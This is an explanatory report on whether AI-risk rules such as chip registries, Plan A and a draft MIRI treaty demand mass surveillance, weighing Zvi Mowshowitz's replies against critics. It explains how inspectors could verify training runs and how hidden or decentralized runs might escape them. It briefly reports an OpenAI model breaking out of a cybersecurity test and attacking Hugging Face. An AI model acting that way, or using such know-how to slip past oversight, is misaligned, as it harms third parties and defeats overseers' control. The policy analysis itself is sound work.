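# Does AI-risk regulation require totalitarian surveillance? Zvi Mowshowitz's reply and his critics' answers

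## What regulators would watch, and why critics call it totalitarian

Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed rules to control or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. These range from making AI companies publish their safety plans to halting progress worldwide by treaty. Critics have objected to nearly all of them by arguing that only a global surveillance state or a world government could enforce them. Some of these critics are accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some argue from libertarian premises about property and state power, and some fit neither description.

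Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, regularly argues against the objection. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, to arrive fairly soon, and he thinks that by default it will probably kill everyone. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that for years people have treated any control on chips or models as authoritarian dystopia. He answers that dealing with something this big often has real downsides, but that nobody should equate such measures with authoritarianism, let alone totalitarianism. The strength of his answer depends on what inspectors would look at, which differs enormously between proposals.

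### Why regulators look to compute

AI developers make a model in a training run, a very large computation whose size they measure in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model to answer requests is a separate process called inference. Both require processing power, which is called compute.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why a regulator would start with computing power, or compute. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, but AI chips, the specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100, are physical objects, which makes them easier to govern. They are detectable because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a big data center that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable because a supplier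 can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas nobody can recall a model file once it has spread online. Compute is also quantifiable, so a law can set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run is regulated. The supply chain is concentrated, since only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

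New York's new AI law applies above 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, would take a little over three months to reach the threshold.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the limits of compute governance, their name for regulating AI through its chips and data centers. Some small, specialized models could be dangerous without using much compute. They also list threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of the approach, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing altogether. Compute governance can regulate the making of a powerful model much more easily than its use. One copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so it is extremely difficult to find out which computers are running it.

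### Four levels of proposal

The mildest rules require disclosure and are already law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration is already open. All three states rely on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports, as John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

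Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the New York law, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.

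The people under scrutiny are therefore the staff of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and the law mainly requires paperwork from them. There are also few regulators. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general added an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

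**Tracking and licensing chips.** This kind of oversight focuses on hardware rather than documents. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs, and workload monitoring designed to protect customers' privacy. They also describe stronger tools, such as physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together, though they disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable. The state would watch chipmakers, their customers, cloud providers and the owners of large data centers.

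Parts of this already exist, mostly to keep chips out of China. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants to go further and recommends location verification for the chips to counter smuggling (CNAS, 2026).

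In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario built around Plan A, its recommendation for a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026) outlines the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but isn't one of its named authors, so his account is friendly.

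Neither government trusts the other, and the deal has to work even if both want to cheat. The two countries therefore take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centers that each side can audit. The planners estimate they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and the planners could trace many of the rest through sales records. Companies keep training models, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

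Alexander lists the chip rules one by one in a second essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need further permission to resell.
- Data centers register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time.
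- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

An H100 costs about $40,000, so these rules don't cover phones and laptops. Ordinary users would notice two other provisions. After 2030 the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would enforce this rule against the companies, and nobody would search private computers for old copies. If world production of consumer hardware seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might also cap it through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI.

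**A global halt.** The most restrictive proposals would stop progress toward superintelligence everywhere. The best known is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a TIME magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked governments to close all large clusters of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip), track every GPU sold, and cap the compute that anyone, including militaries, may use for training. The cap would fall over the years as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He later denied calling for the first use of nuclear weapons.

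MIRI's staff have since turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. The coalition's officials would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10^22. The prohibition starts a hundred times lower than New York's reporting threshold and would cover models already in use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 16 H100s would take less than three weeks to reach the monitored level and about five years to reach the prohibited one.

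Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a small company could afford. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work aimed at the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills. A state that broke the rules would face diplomacy and sanctions, and then unspecified "other means".

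Plan A considers a halt of this kind, called Plan S for "Shut It All Down". According to Mowshowitz, Plan A is sympathetic to the halt but does not recommend it, on the grounds that the agreement would be unstable and hard to sell.

### The critics' argument

The strongest version of the critics' case combines arguments from several writers. In this version, anyone with enough computers can build dangerous AI anywhere, so one defector is enough to defeat a ban. Enforcers must therefore watch every computer in every country, and because some governments will refuse, some power must be able to coerce every state. How much of this is true depends heavily on the proposal.

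*AI doomers will doom us*, the script of Vivek Haldar's video response to Yudkowsky, makes the fullest case that regulating AI would require surveillance of computers. Haldar argues that enforcers would start by inspecting every data center and making manufacturers build GPUs that report malicious workloads. But because developers could also train a dangerous model on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, he says enforcers would then have to police all computation, end encryption, monitor every chip factory and watch for unusual electricity use.

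The argument depends mostly on the step from GPUs to CPUs, but Haldar doesn't estimate how many CPUs it would take. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. On that estimate, the claim that dangerous AI can come from anywhere is wrong, for now, about training the leading models. It is right about running finished models, which matters for any rule that tries to control models already in circulation.

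Regulating AI training may eventually require the surveillance critics fear, and safety researchers have been among the plainest in admitting it. Scher and colleagues write that if algorithms keep improving at their historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and watching data centers will no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and consider it morally undesirable to try, so their proposed treaty restricts research as well as chips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already raised the general concern in his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world" hypothesis. He argued that if some future technology let small groups devastate civilization, preventing it might take far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance.

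The two camps nearly agree about defectors. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that has worked on digital policy for two decades, addressed the problem in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause. IGP (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could force a large state to stop. It concludes that a pause "just does not work", and that if it did, it would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. IGP sounds closer to the libertarians than to the accelerationists, because it worries about the militarization of AI and about national security overriding individual rights and innovators' opportunities.

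Scher and colleagues start from almost the same facts as IGP. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. IGP infers that a pause is hopeless, but they infer that it must be global because "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone."

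The argument about defectors has much less force against the milder proposals. A New York disclosure law still yields reports from the companies it covers, though it does nothing about laboratories abroad. Plan A allows for some cheating. It assumes that China hides the missing 1.5% of chips and uses them as dangerously as it can, and calculates that a decisive advantage would still take more than a decade to emerge. The plan's whole timetable depends on that calculation.

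None of the four levels involves watching every computer, but published proposals do include some of what Haldar feared. Scher and colleagues list monitoring power consumption as one way to find hidden chips, and they want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to show how owners are using them. Plan A's remote halt is a similar measure. Neither proposal includes banning encryption or policing ordinary CPUs. Haldar would prefer scientists to regulate themselves, as biologists did when they met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for recombinant DNA research. His other example of success, nuclear weapons control, supports his case less because it has involved a good deal of government inspection.

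The charge of world government fits the global halt best. Yudkowsky's airstrikes and the treaty's escalating penalties would both require a coalition strong enough to override a country that refuses. Even there, "world government" is a loose description, because the draft treaty puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. That looks more like a cartel of two powers. Plan A needs the same two powers to agree, and would offer other countries data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth to win their support. State disclosure laws don't need any foreign government's consent.

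Other critics use the word "totalitarian" without relying on this chain. Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter *From the New World* and argues on the accelerationist side, applied it to a 2023 paper that proposed government oversight of frontier AI developers. Chau's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. He calls the paper's proposals a competent plan for putting AI companies under government control, and expects the state to end up using the companies against individuals. But he concedes that going after AI and hardware companies "at least doesn't include normal users". Chau objects to state command of an industry rather than, as Haldar does, to surveillance of a population, so his complaint could apply even to a modest licensing scheme.

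Chau also accepts most of the technical case for compute governance. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, his response to Sastry and colleagues, he agrees that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict without violating constitutional rights. He adds that a full crackdown on AI would take orders of magnitude more force than a partial one on hardware, given how many chips people already own. He thinks a compute cap that is the same for every company would, in theory, be the best compromise between the two camps. But he does not expect the political process to produce one, and he doubts that a state with a chip registry would leave the chips alone for long.

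Plan A revived this debate in the summer of 2026. Semafor (2026) reported early criticism from accelerationists, but some of the sharper objections came from others. In exchanges that Mowshowitz reproduces, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok made the most recognizably libertarian objection, that nobody should make big sacrifices of property rights, or give new institutions so much power, without a very clear picture of the danger and its remedy. The technologist Ramez Naam reviewed the plan's restrictions and concluded that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam is not an accelerationist by this report's definition, since he favors third-party audits and more work on AI safety. He grants that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but still calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian."

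## Mowshowitz's reply: inspect an industry, not a population

Mowshowitz gave his fullest answer to the surveillance charge in June 2023, in a weekly AI roundup in his newsletter. He was replying to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is not an accelerationist. Narayanan had evidently imagined limits on compute reaching Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and LAN parties, where gamers connect their computers in one room. Mowshowitz answered that it was very odd to worry about a LAN party with enough hardware and time to train a frontier model, and that regulators could find a workaround if it ever mattered.

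Narayanan made a better argument than this one in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which he and Sayash Kapoor published the same month. They argued that a government that licensed AI models would have to watch data centers, and that this would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" as training got cheaper. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry in a few big companies. Mowshowitz replied that a license can hardly both be unenforceable and stifle competition, unless it burdens some developers without stopping the dangerous ones. Kapoor and Narayanan were describing something close to that exception, since they expected malicious developers to ignore the rules.

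### Treating chips like other regulated goods

Mowshowitz starts, as Sastry and colleagues do, from the concentrated supply chain for advanced chips. He calls these chips the most complex and difficult physical objects to manufacture in human history. Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government can regulate it at a few points and leave everyone else alone.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reject the premise that AI has a physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that made nuclear nonproliferation somewhat enforceable. They argue that the core techniques are well known and that rivals catch up within months. But nobody can train the largest models without a great many chips, so chips are a good deal like uranium at that stage. Their argument is much stronger for finished models.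 They also call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, though one that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Mowshowitz also argues that if the US government can regulate anything as interstate commerce, it can regulate the trade in these chips and enforce the rules as it does other trade rules. This establishes that Congress has the power to act, but not which searches the Constitution would allow. The argument doesn't apply to other countries.

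He would rely on warrants for searches. Officials who suspected a data center of an illegal training run could ask a judge for permission to enter, as they would for any other building. Training a frontier model takes more than a few hours, and a three-month run like the one in the earlier example would leave time for a hearing and perhaps an appeal. But a warrant requires grounds for suspicion, so somebody must already be collecting information about where the chips are.

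Mowshowitz suggests locating the chips with the technology that already lets governments track smartphones. He adds that the system could be designed to reveal nothing until too many chips were in one place, so it would never identify the owner of a few. How much privacy this gives depends on who sets the threshold and how easily they can lower it.

He did suggest a rough level. That month the startup Inflection AI had a cluster of 3,584 H100s, and Mowshowitz remarked that authorities might someday want to ask questions about a cluster of that size. It is more than 200 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. By the same arithmetic as before, it would take over two years to reach 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz also thought it unrealistic to restrict models below the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and hoped at most for a limit around the level of its successor.

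A stricter rule might need less monitoring. Yudkowsky had proposed keeping all AI chips in registered data centers, while Mowshowitz had been thinking of limits only on large concentrations. Mowshowitz granted that Yudkowsky's rule could be far easier to enforce. An inspector who finds an AI chip outside a registered data center has found a violation, and doesn't need to know what the chip was computing or how many others its owner has. The drawback is that people with small, harmless uses would have to rent chips from a registered data center. Mowshowitz asked how those customers would keep their data private and how to distinguish a data-center chip from an ordinary one, but he didn't settle either question. Plan A later adopted a version of Yudkowsky's rule.

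Finally, he compares AI regulation with existing surveillance and bans. Phones already let governments follow most people most of the time, and the law forbids websites to host child sexual abuse images. He asks which current laws would survive if banning one thing and enforcing the ban made a surveillance state. He respects libertarians who apply that standard consistently and would abolish the drug laws and the Food and Drug Administration, but he objects to people who apply it only to AI.

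The comparison with phones is weak, because existing surveillance doesn't justify more of it. Mowshowitz partly answers this objection by saying that he would gladly support much stronger privacy protections elsewhere as part of a deal, but no government has offered one. The comparison with other laws is better, as long as violations are hard to hide. Thirty thousand H100s are hard to hide because they draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. But an illegal image, Mowshowitz's own example, fits on any phone, and the effort to suppress such images has become intrusive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to scan private messages for them. This suggests what enforcement might look like if dangerous AI ever became that easy to hide, and Mowshowitz concedes that decades from now governments might have to choose between restricting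 ordinary hardware and letting anyone train a dangerous system.

### Checking a training run without seeing the data

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. For a way to check that, Mowshowitz pointed to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. The paper proposes a way for inspectors to enforce rules on large training runs while developers keep their models and data confidential. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.

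Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, over and over. Shavit's scheme uses the weights as evidence:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records of every training run, detailed enough to prove how the run produced those weights.
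3. Inspectors retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the records. If a snapshot matches no declared run, or matches one that broke the rules, they have caught a violation.
4. Governments follow chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Sampling works because a big training run uses so many chips. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a company secretly trains a model on 30,000 of them. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If the company uses only 1,000 chips, that chance rises to about 90%, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back down to 5%. Inspectors can therefore find very large runs by checking a few chips, but they have to check more as the runs that matter get smaller.

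Shavit offered "a high-level solution design" that isolates a set of open problems, and wrote that if nobody can solve them, the design will have to change or its guarantees will have to shrink. One of these problems is how a developer can prove that a given set of records produced a given set of weights. A reader quoted Shavit's caveat to Mowshowitz in a comment headed with the title of Mowshowitz's own argument, *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*. The reader also doubted that a government would choose the version of the system that collects the least. Mowshowitz had written elsewhere in the same roundup that he had seen claims that such monitoring could respect privacy, but that he could not evaluate them.

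The same comment shows that the heading is too strong. It quotes an AI policy researcher who saw no plausible way to manage a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) without either global surveillance or globally centralized power. The researcher was making a prediction, and about a later and more dangerous stage than the chip rules Mowshowitz was defending. Still, at least one person in AI policy was publicly saying roughly what the critics feared. Mowshowitz would have been safer denying that chip rules amount to a surveillance state than denying that anyone wants one.

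### What he concedes

Mowshowitz admits that compute rules raise grave privacy concerns, though he thinks existing surveillance raises graver ones. He also accepts that anyone who asks for such a regime must meet a high burden by showing that it is necessary and working out exactly how it would operate.

Most of what Mowshowitz defends extends familiar regulation to a new product. His largest concession is that one part would be a real break with existing practice. Countries that sign an agreement might enforce it against countries that don't, by means that go beyond trade restrictions. In extreme cases, far in the future, a violation might even justify military action. This makes the charge of world government stronger than the charge of mass surveillance, because coercing a state is different from watching its citizens.

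He tries to make the break seem less drastic by comparing it with how governments already treat terrorism and states that seek weapons of mass destruction. If a country were about to lose control of its nuclear arsenal, he is confident that others would not insist on following the letter of international law. He is probably right, but such enforcement has included the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake is less likely with large data centers because they are easier to find than laboratories, but the risk would rise if the agreement also covered small clusters or research.

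### The comparison with controlled medicines

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), Alexander made the case about ordinary regulation more precisely by separating a rule's direct harms from its indirect ones. A ban on cocaine directly deprives people who enjoy the drug. Indirectly, its enforcement led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and it strengthened the cartels. Critics who call chip rules Orwellian must mean indirect harms, and Alexander asks why paperwork for chip factories would cause them.

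Mowshowitz's model is US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies do much the same and must also prove that they are secure against theft. They record each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system greatly annoys doctors and patients and occasionally contributes to crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and hardly anyone thinks these rules have made the country a panopticon. Chip factories are fewer than drug factories and belong to bigger companies, so he expects them to be easier to regulate.

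Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. He also guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of US industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. The estimates behind that figure include his own, from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and one from a chip expert he consulted, from the 20th to the 95th.

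The comparison makes Plan A look more intrusive than it is in one respect, because the medicine database records what individual patients buy and Plan A's chip rules reach only businesses. It makes Plan A look less intrusive in another, because the plan would eventually let China stop chips in American data centers, and no foreign government can halt an American pharmacy. Federal law treats both Xanax and cocaine as controlled substances, but the raids came with cocaine, which smugglers supply. The comparison with Xanax therefore depends on AI chips continuing to come from a few companies that have a lot to lose, and some AI chips are already smuggled.

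Alexander also points out that much of this regulation already exists and hardly anyone noticed. In January 2026, the Trump administration adopted a policy allowing the sale of certain chips to China. It required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities as banks do, and to show that those customers verify theirs. Chipmakers also had to certify the physical security of their customers' customers and have a third-party laboratory test the chips' performance. As far as Alexander knows, the critics of Plan A expressed no opinion on these rules. The example supports his complaint about selective outrage better than it supports Plan A, since rules for selling to a rival country are easier to accept than a domestic registry of everyone's chips.

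### Plan A and after

Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A, but he wants people to study it seriously and improve it. His longer replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mostly address Ramez Naam, who he thinks makes a good version of the objection that the plan is authoritarian. He thinks Naam compares the plan with an imaginary world in which companies race ahead without major restrictions and nothing goes badly wrong, while he himself compares it with the catastrophe he expects by default. He thinks no known light-touch measure would do much to prevent that catastrophe, so any workable plan will sacrifice something people hold sacred, and the useful question is which sacrifices do the most good for the least harm.

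He also broadens his 2023 comparison with other laws. He argues that governments restricted people far more during the world wars and Covid than limits on compute would, and that they still do through income tax reporting, the war on drugs, and rules about who may build houses or provide healthcare. He would like to repeal a lot of this, but he doesn't think it makes the United States or Britain authoritarian, and he asks critics to judge limits on compute by the same standard.

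Mowshowitz uses Covid to show that measures that look like crazy violations of liberty become acceptable once the alternative is worse. But the example is awkward for him because he admits in the same essay that he hadn't foreseen how lockdowns would continue indefinitely, without either solving the problem or collapsing. People who fear emergency powers over AI worry that those powers would persist in the same way.

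Naam and Mowshowitz's underlying disagreement is about the forecast. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast AI progress, a risk of losing control, and AI plausibly inclined to antisocial behavior. He thinks diminishing returns make the fast progress improbable. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam, but he agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. He says adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Because the argument for the restrictions rests on a prediction that many people reject, the high burden of proof Mowshowitz accepted in 2023 is hard to meet in public.

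Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right and suggested a way around this. The two sides could agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appeared. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and who would honor it, since AI developers have already rushed past so many supposed red lines.

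He also argues that the charge counts against accelerationists. If they believe that governing compute requires a surveillance state, then speeding up AI will lead governments to think they need one sooner. This argument applies only to accelerationists who expect governments to reach that point.

In August 2026, Nathan Labenz interviewed Mowshowitz in *Pick Your Poison*, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An OpenAI model had recently broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Labenz asked whether companies might agree on safer training methods. Mowshowitz opposed writing such methods into law, because governments move too slowly to correct a bad choice and developers would find worse ways around it. He preferred strict liability, which makes a developer responsible without proof that it was careless. The developer would pay, and might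 even face criminal charges, if its AI did something that would be a crime for a person to do intentionally, unless someone had actively fooled the AI.

Liability needs no chip registry and no inspectors, so it looks like the least intrusive rule Mowshowitz has proposed. It could still increase private surveillance, because a developer that must pay for harm its model does on a customer's behalf has a strong reason to read the customer's requests and keep records of them. Liability also applies only after the harm, and only if someone is left to sue, so it can't be his whole answer to a risk of extinction.

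He thought delaying public releases was the wrong way to slow AI down. A company that holds back a model can still use it internally to build the next one, and he worries most about the automation of AI research inside the labs. He would instead restrict training runs and the computing power companies may use for models they haven't released. He would support such limits if AI were about to take over AI research on a large scale, or if its misuse in biology or hacking became too dangerous to handle in other ways. To argue that people would lose little, he imagined telling people in 2020 that they could only ever use AI three months behind the best. They would still get nearly everything they wanted after that delay.

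Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a limit on unreleased models, because inspectors would also have to know which models a company was running on its chips and how much it was running them. That would take more access to the labs than New York's law gives. They would still be inspecting only the staff of a few companies.

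## Can oversight stay narrow as AI gets cheaper to train?

Inspectors can check only a few companies as long as nobody else can train a dangerous model. Critics of compute governance reply that this won't last. As training methods improve, training the same model takes fewer chips. Eventually, someone may be able to train a dangerous model with a set of chips that fits in an office, or on ordinary computers linked together. A government that still wanted to prevent such training would have to inspect offices and ordinary computers too.

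The reader who quoted Shavit's caveat to Mowshowitz also predicted, in the same 2023 comment, that proposals for watching special chips would become more invasive once decentralized training succeeded. This method trains one model on chips in many places linked over the internet. Researchers were already working on it, and the reader thought they could well succeed, though with some loss of efficiency.

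Mowshowitz had already conceded much of this in the roundup. He wrote that the margin for error would shrink and that restrictions might have to tighten. He thought the choice over ordinary hardware might come decades from now, or never, and that if it came, people would make it with whatever they had learned by then. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly restrictions might have to tighten than about whether they might have to.

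### How fast the number of chips could fall

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. For example, about 29,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can train a model that needs 10^26 operations today in 100 days. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the number of H100s needed after *t* years is 29,000 divided by 6^*t*.

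| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $190 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $32 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $5 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 | $900,000 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | $150,000 |

On these numbers, even the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop working fairly soon. After about two and a half years, the training run would fall below the 10^24 operations at which the treaty's prohibition starts. After a little over four years, it would fit on the 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring. Chips are also getting about 30% cheaper each year for the same computing power, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so the hardware in the last row might cost around $25,000.

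The illustration assumes a constant rate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the model would still need about 120 chips after five years and would take nearly seven to fit on 16. Gains measured on huge training runs also may not carry over to tiny ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale, or even do harm, and become useful only as the training run grows. Davidson thinks this effect matters little to whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. It matters more here, because the table follows one capability down from 29,000 chips to four.

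The second assumption is that defenses won't improve, so a model that is dangerous today will stay equally dangerous. This is probably too pessimistic for hacking, because by the time a small firm can train a model that finds today's software flaws, defenders will have had years to find and fix them with better models. The assumption is more plausible for engineered viruses, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

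So the table is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But Mowshowitz wrote of "decades", and for the number of chips to take even two decades to fall from 29,000 to 16, efficiency would have to improve by less than 50% a year.

### Frontier models below the threshold

The laws that set their threshold at 10^26 training operations have a more immediate problem. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

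California's SB 53 includes the later stages of training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that Kaplan's figure includes them too, so leaving them out doesn't explain the shortfall. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

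Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53. The National Law Review explains that the law applies to a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded it. But a competitor could release a model as good as most of Anthropic's without ever coming under the law.

When the law was new, lawyers at Orrick warned of the opposite problem, that growing investment and better hardware would push more models over the compute threshold and bring more developers under the law. Both can happen at once if wasteful developers cross the threshold while efficient ones stay below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, so the state could lower the threshold. At 10^25 operations, a developer would still need about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, far more than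 a hobbyist would have. But the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a libertarian assessment, approves of the law partly because the compute and revenue thresholds keep its scope clear and narrow "for now", and each cut to the compute threshold would weaken that reason for approval.

A rule based on revenue alone would still cover Anthropic and OpenAI however efficient they became, but it would not cover a start-up or state laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales. SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue test only to developers that already meet its compute test, to decide which of them carry the heaviest duties. A law can also cover a company without covering everything its models do. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face did not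 meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that labs set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan finds this measure useful for research but flawed as a limit, because later training can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan would rather test what finished models can do and whether they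 can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs.

Tests like these solve the problem of labs that train capable models cheaply, since the results don't depend on what a model cost to train. They don't help with unknown developers, because an evaluator can test a model only after learning that it exists. Outsiders can look for the chips used in training, so even if governments stopped using the threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which known models to regulate, they would still need to track chips to find the unknown ones.

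Kaplan's disclosure also bears on Plan A. The plan would ban new open-weight models and require companies to publish the research behind their models. Any company with enough licensed chips could then build something comparable, and no single company or government would control the technology. The planners considered this safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use the research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked whether this would still be safe if frontier models need so little compute, since a hidden project could use the published research too. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, and that the pause could not last as long.

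Vladimir Nesov, a third commenter, replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, which corresponds to the 29,000 chips in the table's first row.

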